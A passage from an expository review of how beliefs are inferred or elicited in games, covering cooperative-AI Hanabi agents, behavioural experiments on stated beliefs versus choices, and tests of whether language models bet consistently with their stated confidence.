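With the instruction, the models took the safe option in every round. Hayler and colleagues say that off-belief learning would behave similarly, because it interprets even a code that has just worked several times as random moves. They prefer this kind of failure to relying on codes that may not match. Here, however, playing safe was clearly the worse failure when the partners were copies. When programs by different models were paired, the average was 36 with the instruction and 25 without it, but the second average has a standard error of 14.

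Hayler and colleagues report that the strongest language models in an earlier Hanabi benchmark averaged about 15 points, even though they had help making deductions and were scored leniently, while the best specialised zero-shot methods score above 24.

### What a deceiver could do

Grounded beliefs give some protection against a partner who wants the team to fail. In Hanabi, such a partner could hint at unplayable cards, and a player who took every hint as an instruction to play would soon lose all three lives. A grounded player would not play a card just because someone hinted at it. In the cat-and-dog game, a grounded Bob ignores a misleading light and takes the 0.5 payoff.

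Off-belief learning protects an agent only in how it interprets past moves. It still assumes that the partner will act well in future, so Alice would give up 5 points to show a hostile Bob the animal, and he could then guess wrong on purpose and leave them with −15.

An agent that ignores its opponent's choices can do worse even if the opponent deceives no one. In the betting game from the previous section, a grounded caller thinks a bet is equally likely to come from a strong or a weak hand. Calling then seems to earn (3 − 1)/2 = 1 chip on average, so the caller always calls. Against a bettor who never bluffs, this caller earns 0.50 chips per hand, less than the 0.67 that the equilibrium policy guarantees.

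Adding levels does not solve this. If T is close to 0, the levels go round in a circle:

| Level | Caller's belief that a bet is a bluff | Caller | Bettor with a weak hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Always calls | Never bluffs |
| 2 | 0 | Always folds | Always bluffs |
| 3 | 1/2 | Always calls | Never bluffs |

Each caller responds to the bettor one level below, and each bettor anticipates the caller at its own level. No level reaches the equilibrium.

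Hu and colleagues left zero-sum and mixed-motive games for future work. They suggested that training on beliefs averaged over the lower levels might lead to an equilibrium. This approach resembles fictitious play, where the overall frequency of each move can settle even while the players keep cycling between moves.

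## The view that people act on the beliefs they state

We can find out what ReBeL or a de Weerd agent believes by looking at how its designers made it compute beliefs. We can't do this with people, and a person's choice shows only a range of beliefs they might hold. A formula such as fictitious play uses only past moves, but a player may also have spotted a pattern or imagined being in the opponent's place. Only the player can combine all of this into one number, so on this view we should ask for that number and pay for accuracy.

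If this is correct, the beliefs that people state should predict their choices better than beliefs computed from the history of play.

### Sixty rounds of Green and Red

Nyarko and Schotter tested this prediction with the constant-sum game described in the first section, in which Player 1 should play Green if the chance that Player 2 will play Green is above 0.4. Economics undergraduates played it for sixty rounds in one of four experiments:

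| Experiment | Students | Opponent | Asked for beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | Same throughout | Yes |
| 2 | 26 | Same throughout | No |
| 3 | 28 | Drawn at random each round | Yes |
| 4 | 30 | Drawn at random each round | No |

Before choosing their own action in Experiments 1 and 3, the students wrote down how likely they thought their opponent was to play each action. They were paid for accuracy using the quadratic scoring rule.

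In Experiment 1, stated beliefs differed from fictitious-play beliefs by about 0.25 on average, and the gap did not shrink over the sixty rounds. For comparison, two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by 0.33 on average. Fictitious-play beliefs soon settle because each new round is a smaller part of the record, but the students changed their stated beliefs by an average of 0.28 from one round to the next.

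The students chose a best response to their stated beliefs about 75% of the time. Their choices matched the best response to fictitious-play beliefs, or to Cournot beliefs, which assume that the opponent will repeat the last move, only about 55% of the time. Random choice would match 50% of the time. The comparison is most informative in rounds where the stated belief and the fictitious-play belief had different best responses. Nyarko and Schotter's counts imply that students followed the stated belief in 540 of these rounds and the fictitious-play belief in 199.

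They also fitted models in which an action becomes steadily more likely as its expected payoff rises. This table shows each model's mean squared prediction error, averaged over students. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25.

| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 0.126 | 0.121 |
| Experience-weighted attraction | 0.198 | 0.170 |
| Weighted fictitious play, with γ fitted to choices | 0.206 | 0.182 |
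| Fictitious play | 0.228 | 0.198 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.247 | 0.235 |

Reinforcement learners repeat whatever has paid well and need no beliefs. Experience-weighted attraction is a hybrid of reinforcement and belief learning.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the other models, because only the stated-belief model gets new information from the student just before each choice. A student might also pick an action on a hunch and then write down a belief that justifies it, so that the belief predicts the choice without causing it. Nyarko and Schotter reply that if students were secretly using fictitious play and justifying it afterwards, their actions would fit both their stated beliefs and their fictitious-play beliefs, but often the actions did not fit both. This rules out fictitious play as the hidden reason for the choices, but students could still have acted on hunches.

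The stated beliefs were also poor forecasts. Students in Experiment 1 earned an average of $4.26 for their predictions. They would have earned $4.43 by reporting fictitious-play beliefs and $4.50 by writing 0.5 every time. Nyarko and Schotter point out that the quadratic payment rule penalises beliefs that vary a lot, and that stated beliefs do better than fictitious play under a linear rule. But a linear rule rewards overconfident reports, so this is weak evidence that the stated beliefs were more accurate. Poor forecasts don't count against the view, though, since people can act on wrong beliefs.

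Asking students for their beliefs may also have made them focus on those beliefs. In Experiment 2, where students were not asked, 59% of choices fitted fictitious play, compared with 55% when they were asked. Nyarko and Schotter conclude that asking made little difference. However, one of their two tests of whether asking changed the fitted learning models gives *p* = 0.0145, which is significant at the usual 5% level, although they describe it as showing no change.

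In Experiment 3, a student's past opponents were a sample of the people they might meet next, so averaging past play made more sense. Students' choices fitted fictitious play 67% of the time, but fitted their stated beliefs 79%.

### How computed beliefs can mislead

In earlier tests of learning models, economists had to compute players' beliefs. They would assume a rule such as weighted fictitious play, then use the players' choices to estimate γ, which sets how quickly old rounds lose weight. Nyarko and Schotter could compare this estimate with the γ that best matched each student's stated beliefs.

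The values that best matched the stated beliefs were mostly close to 1 (all rounds count equally), while those estimated from choices averaged about 0 (only the last round counts). Many of the estimates from choices were negative, as if seeing Green two rounds ago made a student expect Green less. An economist with only the choices would have concluded that the students had very short memories.

A γ of 1 also described the stated beliefs poorly, producing a nearly flat line through the middle of a series that kept swinging up and down. Nyarko and Schotter still take the size of the gap as a warning against trusting estimates that rest on computed beliefs. They also note that a γ estimated from choices is not measured directly. The model fits it together with two other numbers, which link expected payoffs to choices, so its value depends on theirs. Their estimates from choices closely resembled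 those in an earlier study by other economists, so the problem is probably not peculiar to their experiment.

### Beliefs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Green and Red game, a belief about the opponent's next move is enough to determine the best response. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, we need to know what a selfish player believes about the other player's whole strategy to tell whether they are acting on their beliefs. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in the current round, so a selfish player has reason to cooperate only if cooperating affects what the other player does later.

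Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, studied two versions of the game with 302 volunteers. In each round, two players earned 51 points each if both cooperated and 39 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 and the other earned 22. In the finite version, a match lasted eight rounds. In the indefinite version, there was a 7/8 chance of another round after each one.

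Standard theory predicts no cooperation in the finite version. Both players should defect in round 8 because nothing follows it, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 7 either, and so on back to the start. In the indefinite version, cooperation can be an equilibrium because a defector may lose the benefits of future cooperation. The researchers chose the payoffs so that many players would cooperate in the first round of both versions.

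The experimenters did not mention beliefs during the first four matches, to avoid influencing how people approached the game. From the fifth match on, players chose an action in each round and then, before seeing the result, stated the probability that the other player had cooperated. More accurate statements gave them a higher chance of winning a fixed prize, so players did best by stating their true beliefs, even if they disliked risk.

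By the last three matches, average beliefs were within about one percentage point of the actual cooperation rate in the finite version and about two in the first eight rounds of the indefinite version. Errors in some rounds were larger. Players underestimated cooperation at the start of the indefinite version, by 11 points in round 1 and about 6 in round 2. They overestimated it near the end of the finite version, by 9.5 points in round 7 and 3 in round 8.

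The players looked ahead. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they thought the other player was more than 95% likely to cooperate again in the indefinite version, but less than 60% likely in the finite one. Fictitious play within the match would give 100% in both, for any γ from 0 to 1, because the player has seen only cooperation. Players also weren't just repeating what they had seen in earlier matches. In 58% of cases, their belief in round 1 was more than 20 points away from the cooperation rate they had experienced.

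However, among pairs who had always cooperated, players anticipated only about 60% of the fall in cooperation between rounds 6 and 7.

People who expected cooperation were more likely to cooperate, but the same belief could lead to different actions in the two versions. Among those who put the chance of cooperation in round 1 below 50%, 55% cooperated in the finite version and 39% in the indefinite version.

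### Recovering beliefs about whole strategies

Aoyagi and colleagues worked out what players believed about strategies from what they said about single rounds. In a simplified example, a player thinks the other player is using Always Defect, Always Cooperate, or Grim, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good.

1. In round 1, the player states a 0.6 chance of cooperation. Only Always Defect starts by defecting, so it has a probability of 0.4, and the other two share 0.6.
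2. The player then defects while the other cooperates, which rules out Always Defect.
3. In round 2, the player states a 0.1 chance of cooperation. Grim would now punish the defection and Always Cooperate would not, so Always Cooperate has one-tenth of the remaining 0.6.

The player's original beliefs were therefore 0.4 for Always Defect, 0.06 for Always Cooperate and 0.54 for Grim.

The researchers applied this idea to ten strategies. They matched each person to the strategy that best fitted their actions. Then they pooled the statements of everyone matched to the same strategy and estimated the beliefs that best explained those statements, allowing for errors in reporting. The method assumes that people update by Bayes' rule, but not that they choose best responses. Because the strategies were inferred from actions and the beliefs from statements, the two could easily have been inconsistent.

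The commonest strategy in the finite version was T7, which plays like Grim for six rounds and defects from round 7 onwards. T6 and T8 do the same but start defecting in rounds 6 and 8. People who used T7 believed, on average, that 43% of others used T7, 39% used T8 and 18% used Grim. From the payoffs, we can calculate how many points each strategy would earn over a match:

| Player's strategy | Against T7 | Against T8 | Against Grim | Average given these beliefs |
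|---|---|---|---|---|
| T6 | 396 | 396 | 396 | 396.0 |
| T7 | 384 | 408 | 408 | 397.7 |
| T8 | 367 | 396 | 420 | 387.9 |

T7 is the best response, but by less than two points. If these players had thought that more than half of the others used T7, they should have switched to T6. The players who used T6 put a 99% probability on others using T7, so they also chose a best response.

In the finite version, 38% of players used T6 or T7. Another 39% used T8, Grim or Tit-for-Tat, and could expect between 86% and 90% of the best available gain over mutual defection. The main exception was the 12% who always defected. They thought three-quarters of the others used T7, and given that belief, defecting from the start was close to the worst choice.

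In the indefinite version, 84% used strategies that were almost exactly best responses. The main exception was the 11% who always cooperated. They expected most others to do the same, but a selfish player with that belief would always defect. They may have cared about the other player's payoff as well as their own.

In the published version, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) conclude that people's beliefs rationalise their strategies. The evidence is good but less precise than the percentages make it look. T7 users put a 43% probability on their partner also using T7, but this estimate has a standard error of 15 points. The true figure could well be above one half, in which case T6 would have been the better choice. In the indefinite game, a near-best response is fairly easy to achieve if others are cooperative, because Grim, Tit-for-Tat and Always Cooperate never defect against one another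 and so earn the same.

The results also help explain why people cooperate in the finite version. T6 was the best response to what others actually did, but for about 80% of players, the best response to their own beliefs was to cooperate for longer than T6 does. Slight optimism about the last few rounds was enough to keep cooperation going, even among people who acted sensibly on their beliefs.

### Asking about strategies directly

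Gill and Rosokha (2022), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided this reconstruction by asking people about strategies. In each of 25 matches, 394 students picked one of ten strategies and a computer played it for them. In the first and last matches, they also estimated how many of the others had picked each strategy, and were paid for their estimates under the quadratic rule. Gill and Rosokha asked for the estimates after the students had chosen, and gave no warning the first time, so that the question could not affect their first choice.

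In the first match, 25.4% of students chose the exact best response to their stated beliefs, compared with about 10% if they had picked at random. Half chose a strategy whose expected payoff was within 3.15% of the best. Gill and Rosokha set this threshold so that exactly half would meet it, which makes 3.15% the median loss. This percentage slightly understates the students' losses because the total payoff includes the 25 points a round that two players would earn by always defecting.

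Beliefs still predicted behaviour well, accounting for 36% of the variation in cooperation in the first match and 23% in the last. Students at first expected too much cooperation when mutual cooperation was worth 32 points a round and slightly too little when it was worth 48, but both errors had shrunk by the last match.

Students may have assumed that others would choose as they did, which would link their beliefs to their choices even if the beliefs didn't influence the choices. This can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of students, when stating what they believed others would choose, put no more than a fifth of the weight on their own strategy.

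The same data can show how people reason. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, looked for level-1 players, who choose a best response to the belief that others pick strategies at random, and level-2 players, who choose a best response to the belief that others are level-1. When mutual cooperation pays 32, Always Defect can be the best response for either, so the choice alone does not show a player's level. One student who chose it was sure that everyone else would too, which fits level 2. Another expected half of the others to choose it and half to choose a strategy that punishes each defection twice, which fits neither level.

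Gill and Rosokha allowed for some error in both beliefs and choices, and set the tolerance to maximise the share of students who fitted exactly one level:

| Beliefs and choice fit | First match | Last match |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Students moved towards level 2 with experience, and those who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2. But the level-1 group may include people who had no real belief to report, since someone with no idea what others will do might also give each strategy a probability of about 10%. In the first match, 187 of the 394 students belonged to groups whose typical beliefs were close to this, compared with 113 in the last match.

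### Incentives, simplicity and experience

All these experiments paid people for accurate beliefs, and the argument that people reported honestly depends on that payment. None compared paid with unpaid reports, so the experiments do not show how much the payment mattered.

The game also needs to be simple enough for people to work out what their beliefs imply. With two actions and a single dividing line at 0.4, students chose the best response about three-quarters of the time. With ten strategies and no experience against other people, only a quarter did, though the experiments differed in other ways too. Aoyagi and colleagues mention a study in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against robots they knew were using Grim, yet often failed to choose the best response. People can therefore hold a correct belief and report it honestly without knowing how to act on it.

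Experience can help with this, which is why Aoyagi and colleagues based their main results on the last three matches. They also cite evidence that feedback made best responses more common in one-shot games. But sixty rounds of feedback did not bring Nyarko and Schotter's students any closer to fictitious play, which would have earned them more for their predictions. Payment, a simple game and repetition also don't guarantee that stated beliefs will predict choices best, since Rutström and Wilcox found otherwise in repeated matching pennies.

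## The view that stated beliefs and play come apart

Someone can choose an action because it looks good, without forming any clear expectation about the other player. If an experimenter then asks what the other player will do, this person may think hard and honestly report a belief that did not influence the choice. On this view, choosing an action and stating a belief are separate problems, so the stated belief may not explain the action.

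### Fourteen unfamiliar games

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, had volunteers play 14 two-player games with three actions each. The volunteers played each game once and stated how likely their opponent was to choose each action. On average, they failed to choose a best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half the games. If they had chosen at random, they would have failed in two-thirds.

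Careless mistakes could explain some of these failures, so the researchers fitted a single statistical model to the actions and stated beliefs together, allowing for noise. They still rejected the hypothesis that the same beliefs lay behind both. In the working paper of the same title, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2004) say that people seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing.

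A game from a similar experiment, Rey-Biel (2004), *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, shows how this could happen (Player 1's payoffs come first):

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 4, 8 |
| **Middle** | 2, 10 | 11, 1 | 3, 9 |
| **Down** | 1, 11 | 10, 2 | 3, 9 |

Suppose that Player 1 looks only at their own payoffs when choosing an action. Middle has an average payoff of 5.33 and the other two actions have 4.67, so Player 1 chooses Middle, the level-1 choice. When asked what Player 2 will do, Player 1 looks at Player 2's payoffs instead. Left has the highest average, so Player 1 reports 60% for Left, 30% for Right and 10% for Centre. With those probabilities, Up has an expected payoff of 4.7 and Middle only 3.2. Player 1 expects a level-1 opponent but has not chosen the best response to one.

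Polonio and Coricelli (2019), in *Testing the level of consistency between choices and beliefs in games*, point out that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's results show this pattern. Of the five models tested, level 1 best described the choices, yet the stated beliefs also credited opponents with level-1 reasoning, a pattern that random noise would not produce.

Polonio and Coricelli gave the same 14 games to 70 students and recorded their eye movements. The students chose a best response to their stated beliefs 54% of the time. About a third of them studied the other player's payoffs both when choosing and when stating beliefs, and these students tended to expect a level-1 opponent and make the level-2 choice. A similar number looked mainly at their own payoffs when choosing and almost entirely at the other player's when stating beliefs. This group tended to make the level-1 choice and expect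 their opponent to do the same. The more attention students paid to the other player's payoffs while choosing, the more often they acted on their stated beliefs.

Half of the students stated their beliefs for every game before choosing any actions. Thinking about their opponents first did not make their actions significantly more consistent with their beliefs than the other students' actions were.

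However, some of the inconsistency had nothing to do with beliefs. Another group of students compared the two players' payoffs in each outcome, seemingly looking for a fair or cooperative solution. The usual test assumes that players care only about their own payoffs, so it can count these students as inconsistent even if they acted on the beliefs they stated. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker had tested this explanation on their own data and ruled it out.

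### How asking can change play

If people don't normally form explicit beliefs, then asking for them might change what they do. Rutström and Wilcox designed an experiment to detect this. Their students played this version of matching pennies 36 times with the same partner:

| | Column player plays Left | Column player plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player plays Up** | 19, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row player plays Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

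Each point was worth 20 cents, so the row player could win $3.80 in a round and the column player only 20 cents. In 46 pairs, the students reported a probability before every choice and earned up to 10 cents for accuracy under the quadratic rule. Another 46 pairs just named the action they thought their partner would choose and were not paid for these guesses. The remaining 40 pairs answered no questions about beliefs.

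Scored reports changed how the row players behaved early on. Over the first twelve rounds, the difference in play between row players who gave scored reports and those who gave none was borderline (*p* = 0.04 on one test and 0.055 on another). The two groups also differed in how their play changed between the first and last twelve rounds (*p* = 0.027 on both tests). The column players showed no such effect, and naming the likelier action without payment made no significant difference.

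The researchers also estimated what row players believed at the start. Those who answered no questions played as if their partner had an 89% chance of choosing Left, when 40% of partners actually did. Those who gave scored reports played as if the chance were 45%, when the true figure was 35%. The 89% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 29 points, but the inferred beliefs of the row players who answered no questions took perhaps twenty rounds to become as accurate as those of the other group.

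Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the prospect of 19 points draws row players towards Up automatically, and that having to state a probability makes them consider why a partner would avoid Left. They note that players in Rachel Croson's Prisoner's Dilemma, where she found a similar effect, also faced a choice with a strong emotional pull. The evidence outside their game is mixed. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008) review earlier work in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* and report that a later study failed to reproduce Croson's result and that several other experiments found no effect. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also found mostly insignificant effects.

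Asking players to report their beliefs can change how they play, which is a problem for anyone who uses the reports to explain ordinary play. Rutström and Wilcox's belief-based model fitted row players' choices much better when those players gave scored reports than when they answered no questions. An experimenter who always asks could therefore overestimate how much people normally rely on beliefs.

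### Inferring beliefs from the history of play

Rutström and Wilcox then compared the scored reports with beliefs computed from the history of play. They could not simply count best responses, because Up was the best response to every report except zero. Up pays the row player more in the current round whenever the probability of Left is above 0.05, and the students reported probabilities in tenths. Yet row players chose Up only about two-thirds of the time. One good reason to choose Down is that a partner who keeps seeing Up will learn to play Right.

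The researchers' model starts with weighted fictitious play and adds an initial belief, which counts as if the player had already seen a certain number of rounds. It also keeps separate tallies of what the partner did after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The player's belief in Left is a mixture:

belief = θ × (frequency of Left after rounds like the last one) + (1 − θ) × (overall frequency of Left)

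Suppose the partner has played Left 35% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time after a round of Up and Left. With θ at 0.3, the player's belief that Left comes next after such a round is 0.03 + 0.245, or about 0.28. After an outcome that Left has followed half the time, the belief is about 0.40. The separate tallies let beliefs swing from round to round, as reported beliefs do, without the player forgetting the distant past.

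The model then turns the belief into a probability of playing Up. If *B* is the belief in Left, Up pays 19*B* on average and Down pays 1 − *B*, so the advantage of Up in the current round is 20*B* − 1. The model subtracts *c*, the future points that the player expects to lose by teaching the partner to avoid Left:

probability of Up = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(20*B* − 1 − *c*)))

A player with a larger λ responds more sharply to expected payoffs. For row players who gave scored reports, λ averaged about 0.31, and the fitted value of *c* was about 3.4 points early in the game. With these values, the beliefs of 0.28 and 0.40 give probabilities of 58% and 75% for Up. The researchers chose all the model's values to make the observed choices as likely as possible, and allowed players to differ in their sensitivity to payoffs and in their general leaning towards Up.

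This table compares the three kinds of belief for row players who gave scored reports. The middle row is a geometric average calculated from the published measures of fit, and a coin toss would score 50%.

| | Weighted fictitious play | With separate tallies | Stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between belief in Left and playing Up | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Average probability the model gave to the chosen action | 56.2% | 56.6% | 55.9% |
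| Correlation between changes in belief and changes in action | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The inferred beliefs predicted choices only slightly better than the stated ones. The model with separate tallies was significantly better in some tests but not in others, and plain weighted fictitious play was not significantly better in any. The comparison also slightly favoured the inferred beliefs, because the researchers had fitted three extra settings to the same choices. Still, students stated their beliefs immediately before choosing, and a formula that ignored those statements predicted their choices at least as well. This is hard to explain if the statements accurately reported the beliefs behind the choices.

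Rutström and Wilcox rounded the stated beliefs in Nyarko and Schotter's data to the nearest tenth, and the rounded beliefs predicted choices slightly better than the original ones. Coarse reporting therefore does not seem to explain the mismatch between stated beliefs and play.

### Beliefs that do not hold still

One reply is that people do act on their beliefs, but the beliefs keep changing. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked people five times for their beliefs about the same game, without telling them any results. On average, a person's five answers spanned 23 percentage points.

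The games resembled Rutström and Wilcox's. Player 1 earned *X* if the players chose Up and Left and 20 if they chose Down and Right, while Player 2 earned 20 in the other two cases. If *X* is 80, for example, Player 1 should choose Up when they believe the probability of Left is above 20%. If that belief moves between 10% and 33%, Player 1 should sometimes choose Up and sometimes Down.

Friedman and Ward argue that at least part of the variation in people's answers came from changes in their beliefs, rather than from carelessness in writing them down. When someone stated a higher belief than usual, their choices tended to shift in the matching direction. The researchers also calculated how each person would have played with steady beliefs but imperfect choices, and with changing beliefs but perfect choices. The two calculations predicted behaviour equally well on average.

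Changing beliefs could help explain why a formula did so well in Rutström and Wilcox's game, because a formula based on many rounds averages out passing changes that a single report picks up. Friedman and Ward also found noisier beliefs in Player 1, whose payoffs were lopsided like the row player's. But a player who reports a passing belief and then acts on it is still consistent. A mismatch arises only if the belief changes between the report and the choice, and in Rutström and Wilcox's experiment the choice came directly after the report.

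Wolff and Folli, in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, propose that this is what happens. In their model, a person who is unsure how likely an event is has a whole range of probabilities in mind. Each time the person needs a belief, they draw one probability from this range and treat it as correct. They make one draw to choose an action and another to answer the experimenter. If there are two actions and a draw favours the wrong one with probability ε, the choice will match the report with probability

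(1 − ε)² + ε²

because the two draws must either both be right or both be wrong. With ε at 0.2, this is 0.68. Nearly a third of the choices look inconsistent, although the person has acted on a belief every time. Nyarko and Schotter's rate of 75% would need an ε of only about 0.15.

Wolff and Folli tested how quickly beliefs can change by asking 58 people to report the same belief twice, seven seconds apart, in each of six tasks. For 30 of the 58, the two reports implied different best actions in at least half of the tasks. People whose choice had matched their first report were about 20 percentage points more likely to give a second report that agreed with it.

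The evidence that uncertainty causes inconsistency is weaker. In the main experiment, 55 participants chose one of four boxes, trying to avoid the one that a past participant had picked. Before choosing, they saw between 0 and 360 past choices. Overall, 68% of choices were best responses to the stated belief, and more information made no difference. Wolff and Folli then built their model and divided the results by whether the stated belief agreed with the information about which box was least popular. With more information, the fitted rate of best responses rose from about 74% to 81% where the two agreed and fell from 62% to 47% where they didn't. In the model, information that contradicts a person's prior can make them less certain.

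This division depends on the report itself, though. If people act on the information but some report their beliefs carelessly, the careless reports will tend to disagree with both the information and the actions, whether or not those people are uncertain. In a later experiment, the researchers measured people's beliefs before showing them any information, and the pattern disappeared, but they found afterwards that their model had predicted almost no effect in that design. People did act on their beliefs slightly more often when they said they were more certain, by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation of certainty.

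Belief sampling can explain why one person is consistent in some rounds and inconsistent in others, and why difficult games might produce more mismatches. It doesn't explain why Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's volunteers reasoned more deeply in their reports than in their actions. If both came from random draws over the same range, neither should be systematically more sophisticated. It also doesn't directly explain why asking people for their beliefs changed how they played. Perhaps stating a probability narrows the range they draw from. The initial beliefs that Rutström and Wilcox inferred carried as much weight as about five rounds of evidence when players gave scored reports, and a third of a round when they gave none, but both estimates are rough.

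### Hedging between two payments

People may also misreport their beliefs on purpose. When an experiment pays for both play and predictions, a cautious player can use one payment as insurance in case the other is low.

Blanco and colleagues studied whether stated beliefs match behaviour, using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. If the first mover defects, both players get 10. A first mover who cooperates gets 14 if the second mover also cooperates, but 7 if the second mover defects. Each participant also guessed how many of nine others would cooperate as second movers, and could earn up to 15 for the guess.

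Suppose a first mover cooperates and expects seven of the nine to do the same, but worries that only two will. Guessing seven earns 15 if seven cooperate and 10.4 if two do. Guessing four earns 13.3 and 14.3. The lower guess therefore loses 1.7 when the first mover is likely to get 14 from cooperating, and gains 3.9 when they are likely to get 7. If they guess four, an observer would see a pessimistic stated belief alongside a trusting action.

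Experimenters can prevent hedging by choosing at random whether to pay for the game or the guess. Blanco and colleagues compared this design with the usual one and found no evidence of hedging, even when they presented the task as a financial investment. But many people do hedge when the opportunity is obvious and the incentive is strong.

Hedging is unlikely to explain the main results against stated beliefs. Polonio and Coricelli separately drew one game to pay for play and one to pay for beliefs, which left little to hedge, and they still found consistency of only 54% in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's games. In Rutström and Wilcox's experiment, a 10-cent prediction payment could do little to insure a row player against missing $3.80, so hedging also cannot explain why asking for beliefs changed the row players' choices. The payment could do more for a column player with 20 cents at stake,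 but stated beliefs did better for the column players.

People may also misreport their beliefs for reasons other than money. Saying that they expected the other person to be selfish makes their own selfishness look more reasonable, and changing how the payments combine would not remove this motive. In *Do Beliefs Justify Actions or Do Actions Justify Beliefs?*, Andreoni and Sanchez (2014) compared beliefs that people stated after a trust game with beliefs inferred from a later task designed to reveal what they really thought. The two differed most for strategically sophisticated players who had acted selfishly.

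### Why the results can both be right

The raw rates of best response are hard to compare because guessing produces a match half the time with two actions but only a quarter of the time with four. The last column of this table shows how far each group got from guessing (0%) to perfect consistency (100%):

| Study | Game | Payment for reports | Best responses | Distance from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
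| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 actions, 60 rounds | Up to 10 cents per round | 75% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 actions, played once | Quadratic rule | 52% | 28% |
| Polonio and Coricelli | The same 14 games | Up to €10, from a separately drawn game | 54% | 31% |
| Polonio and Coricelli | 4 coordination games, 3 actions, played once | Up to €10, from a separately drawn game | 76% | 64% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 actions, played once | Up to £2, from the same game as play | 73% | 60% |
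| Wolff and Folli | 4 actions against past choices | Chance of €7, from a different round | 68% | 58% |
| Rutström and Wilcox | 2 actions, 36 rounds | Up to 10 cents per round | Not reported | Not reported |

Nyarko and Schotter's students had sixty rounds of practice, yet they were no more consistent by this measure than Rey-Biel's, who played each game once. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's games were unusually difficult. Rey-Biel chose constant-sum games with single-digit payoffs in pounds, and asked how many of ten people would choose each action. He changed all three features together, so we can't tell which mattered most. In the game shown earlier, 84% of choices were best responses, averaged over both roles and two slightly different versions. In the two games that players could not simplify by ruling out bad actions, the rates fell to 48% and 55%, close to the rates in Costa-Gomes and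 Weizsäcker's games.

Rutström and Wilcox found both results in one experiment. Their column players, who had no large prize to tempt them, behaved much like Nyarko and Schotter's students. Asking for their beliefs did not change their play, and their stated beliefs predicted it better than inferred ones did. Only the row players showed the opposite pattern. In the published version, Rutström and Wilcox suggest that being asked may substitute for experience, which would explain why it affected play only in the early rounds. Whether a game is repeated may therefore matter less than whether one action tempts a player before they have thought about the other person.

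The two sides also test different claims. Nyarko and Schotter asked whether reports predict choices better than a few simple formulas do, which can be true even if a quarter of choices contradict the reports. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker used a much stricter test, asking whether one set of beliefs could account for both reports and choices. Aoyagi and colleagues' results for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are compatible with both findings, because Aoyagi and colleagues pooled the reports of everyone who used the same strategy. Pooling averages out the moment-to-moment changes that Friedman and Ward measured, so a group's beliefs can justify its strategy even if many members would give a different answer seven seconds later.

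## The view that a belief is whatever explains both reports and choices

On a third view, reports and choices are both imperfect signs of something hidden, and an agent has a belief to the extent that one hidden quantity predicts both. If people give a different answer seven seconds later, no single report can be exactly what they believe. The same is true of a single choice, because people also choose inconsistently.

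Philosophers call the general form of this view interpretationism. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes it as the view that a belief is a pattern in an agent's behaviour as a whole and need not correspond to any particular thing inside the agent.

### Why a choice alone does not reveal a belief

As the cautious hunter example showed, the same choice can fit different beliefs if we don't know the agent's preferences. Because of this identification problem, Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, recommends asking people for their probabilities instead of inferring them from choices. But if a report and a choice then disagree, we still don't know whether the report is wrong or the preferences are unusual.

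Suppose a language model is judging a game of Werewolf. It reports a 60% chance that Jamie is the werewolf, then declines a bet that gains 2 points if Jamie is and loses 1 point if not. The bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so the model seems to contradict itself. But if the model weighs a lost point *L* times as heavily as a gained one, the bet is worth 1.2 − 0.4*L*, which is negative when *L* is above 3. In that case, the model could believe the 60% it reported and still decline the bet.

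Observing more choices narrows the possibilities. If the model reports 50% for another player, Casey, and accepts the same bet, *L* must be below 2, and no single value of *L* fits both choices. We could still claim that the model weighs losses more heavily when the bet is about Jamie, but if preferences can change from case to case, they can explain any mismatch. A useful test has to limit them, either by telling the agent what to prefer or by assuming that its preferences are the same in every case.

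### Betting against a stated belief

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models an imaginary $100 to bet and asked them to maximise either the expected amount of money or the expected logarithm of that amount, which rewards caution.

The first test used a fair coin and a market that put the chance of heads at 25%. A bettor who wants the most money on average should put all $100 on heads, which buys 400 tickets that each pay $1 if the coin lands heads. The cautious bettor should stake a third of the money. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models got both answers exactly right, and only the small Gemma 2 model ever chose the wrong side.

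The models did much worse on real forecasting questions about events after their training data ended. Pal and colleagues asked for each model's confidence, then showed it the market's probability and asked for a bet. Each model bet on the side its stated confidence favoured in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models often bet on the other side in more than half.

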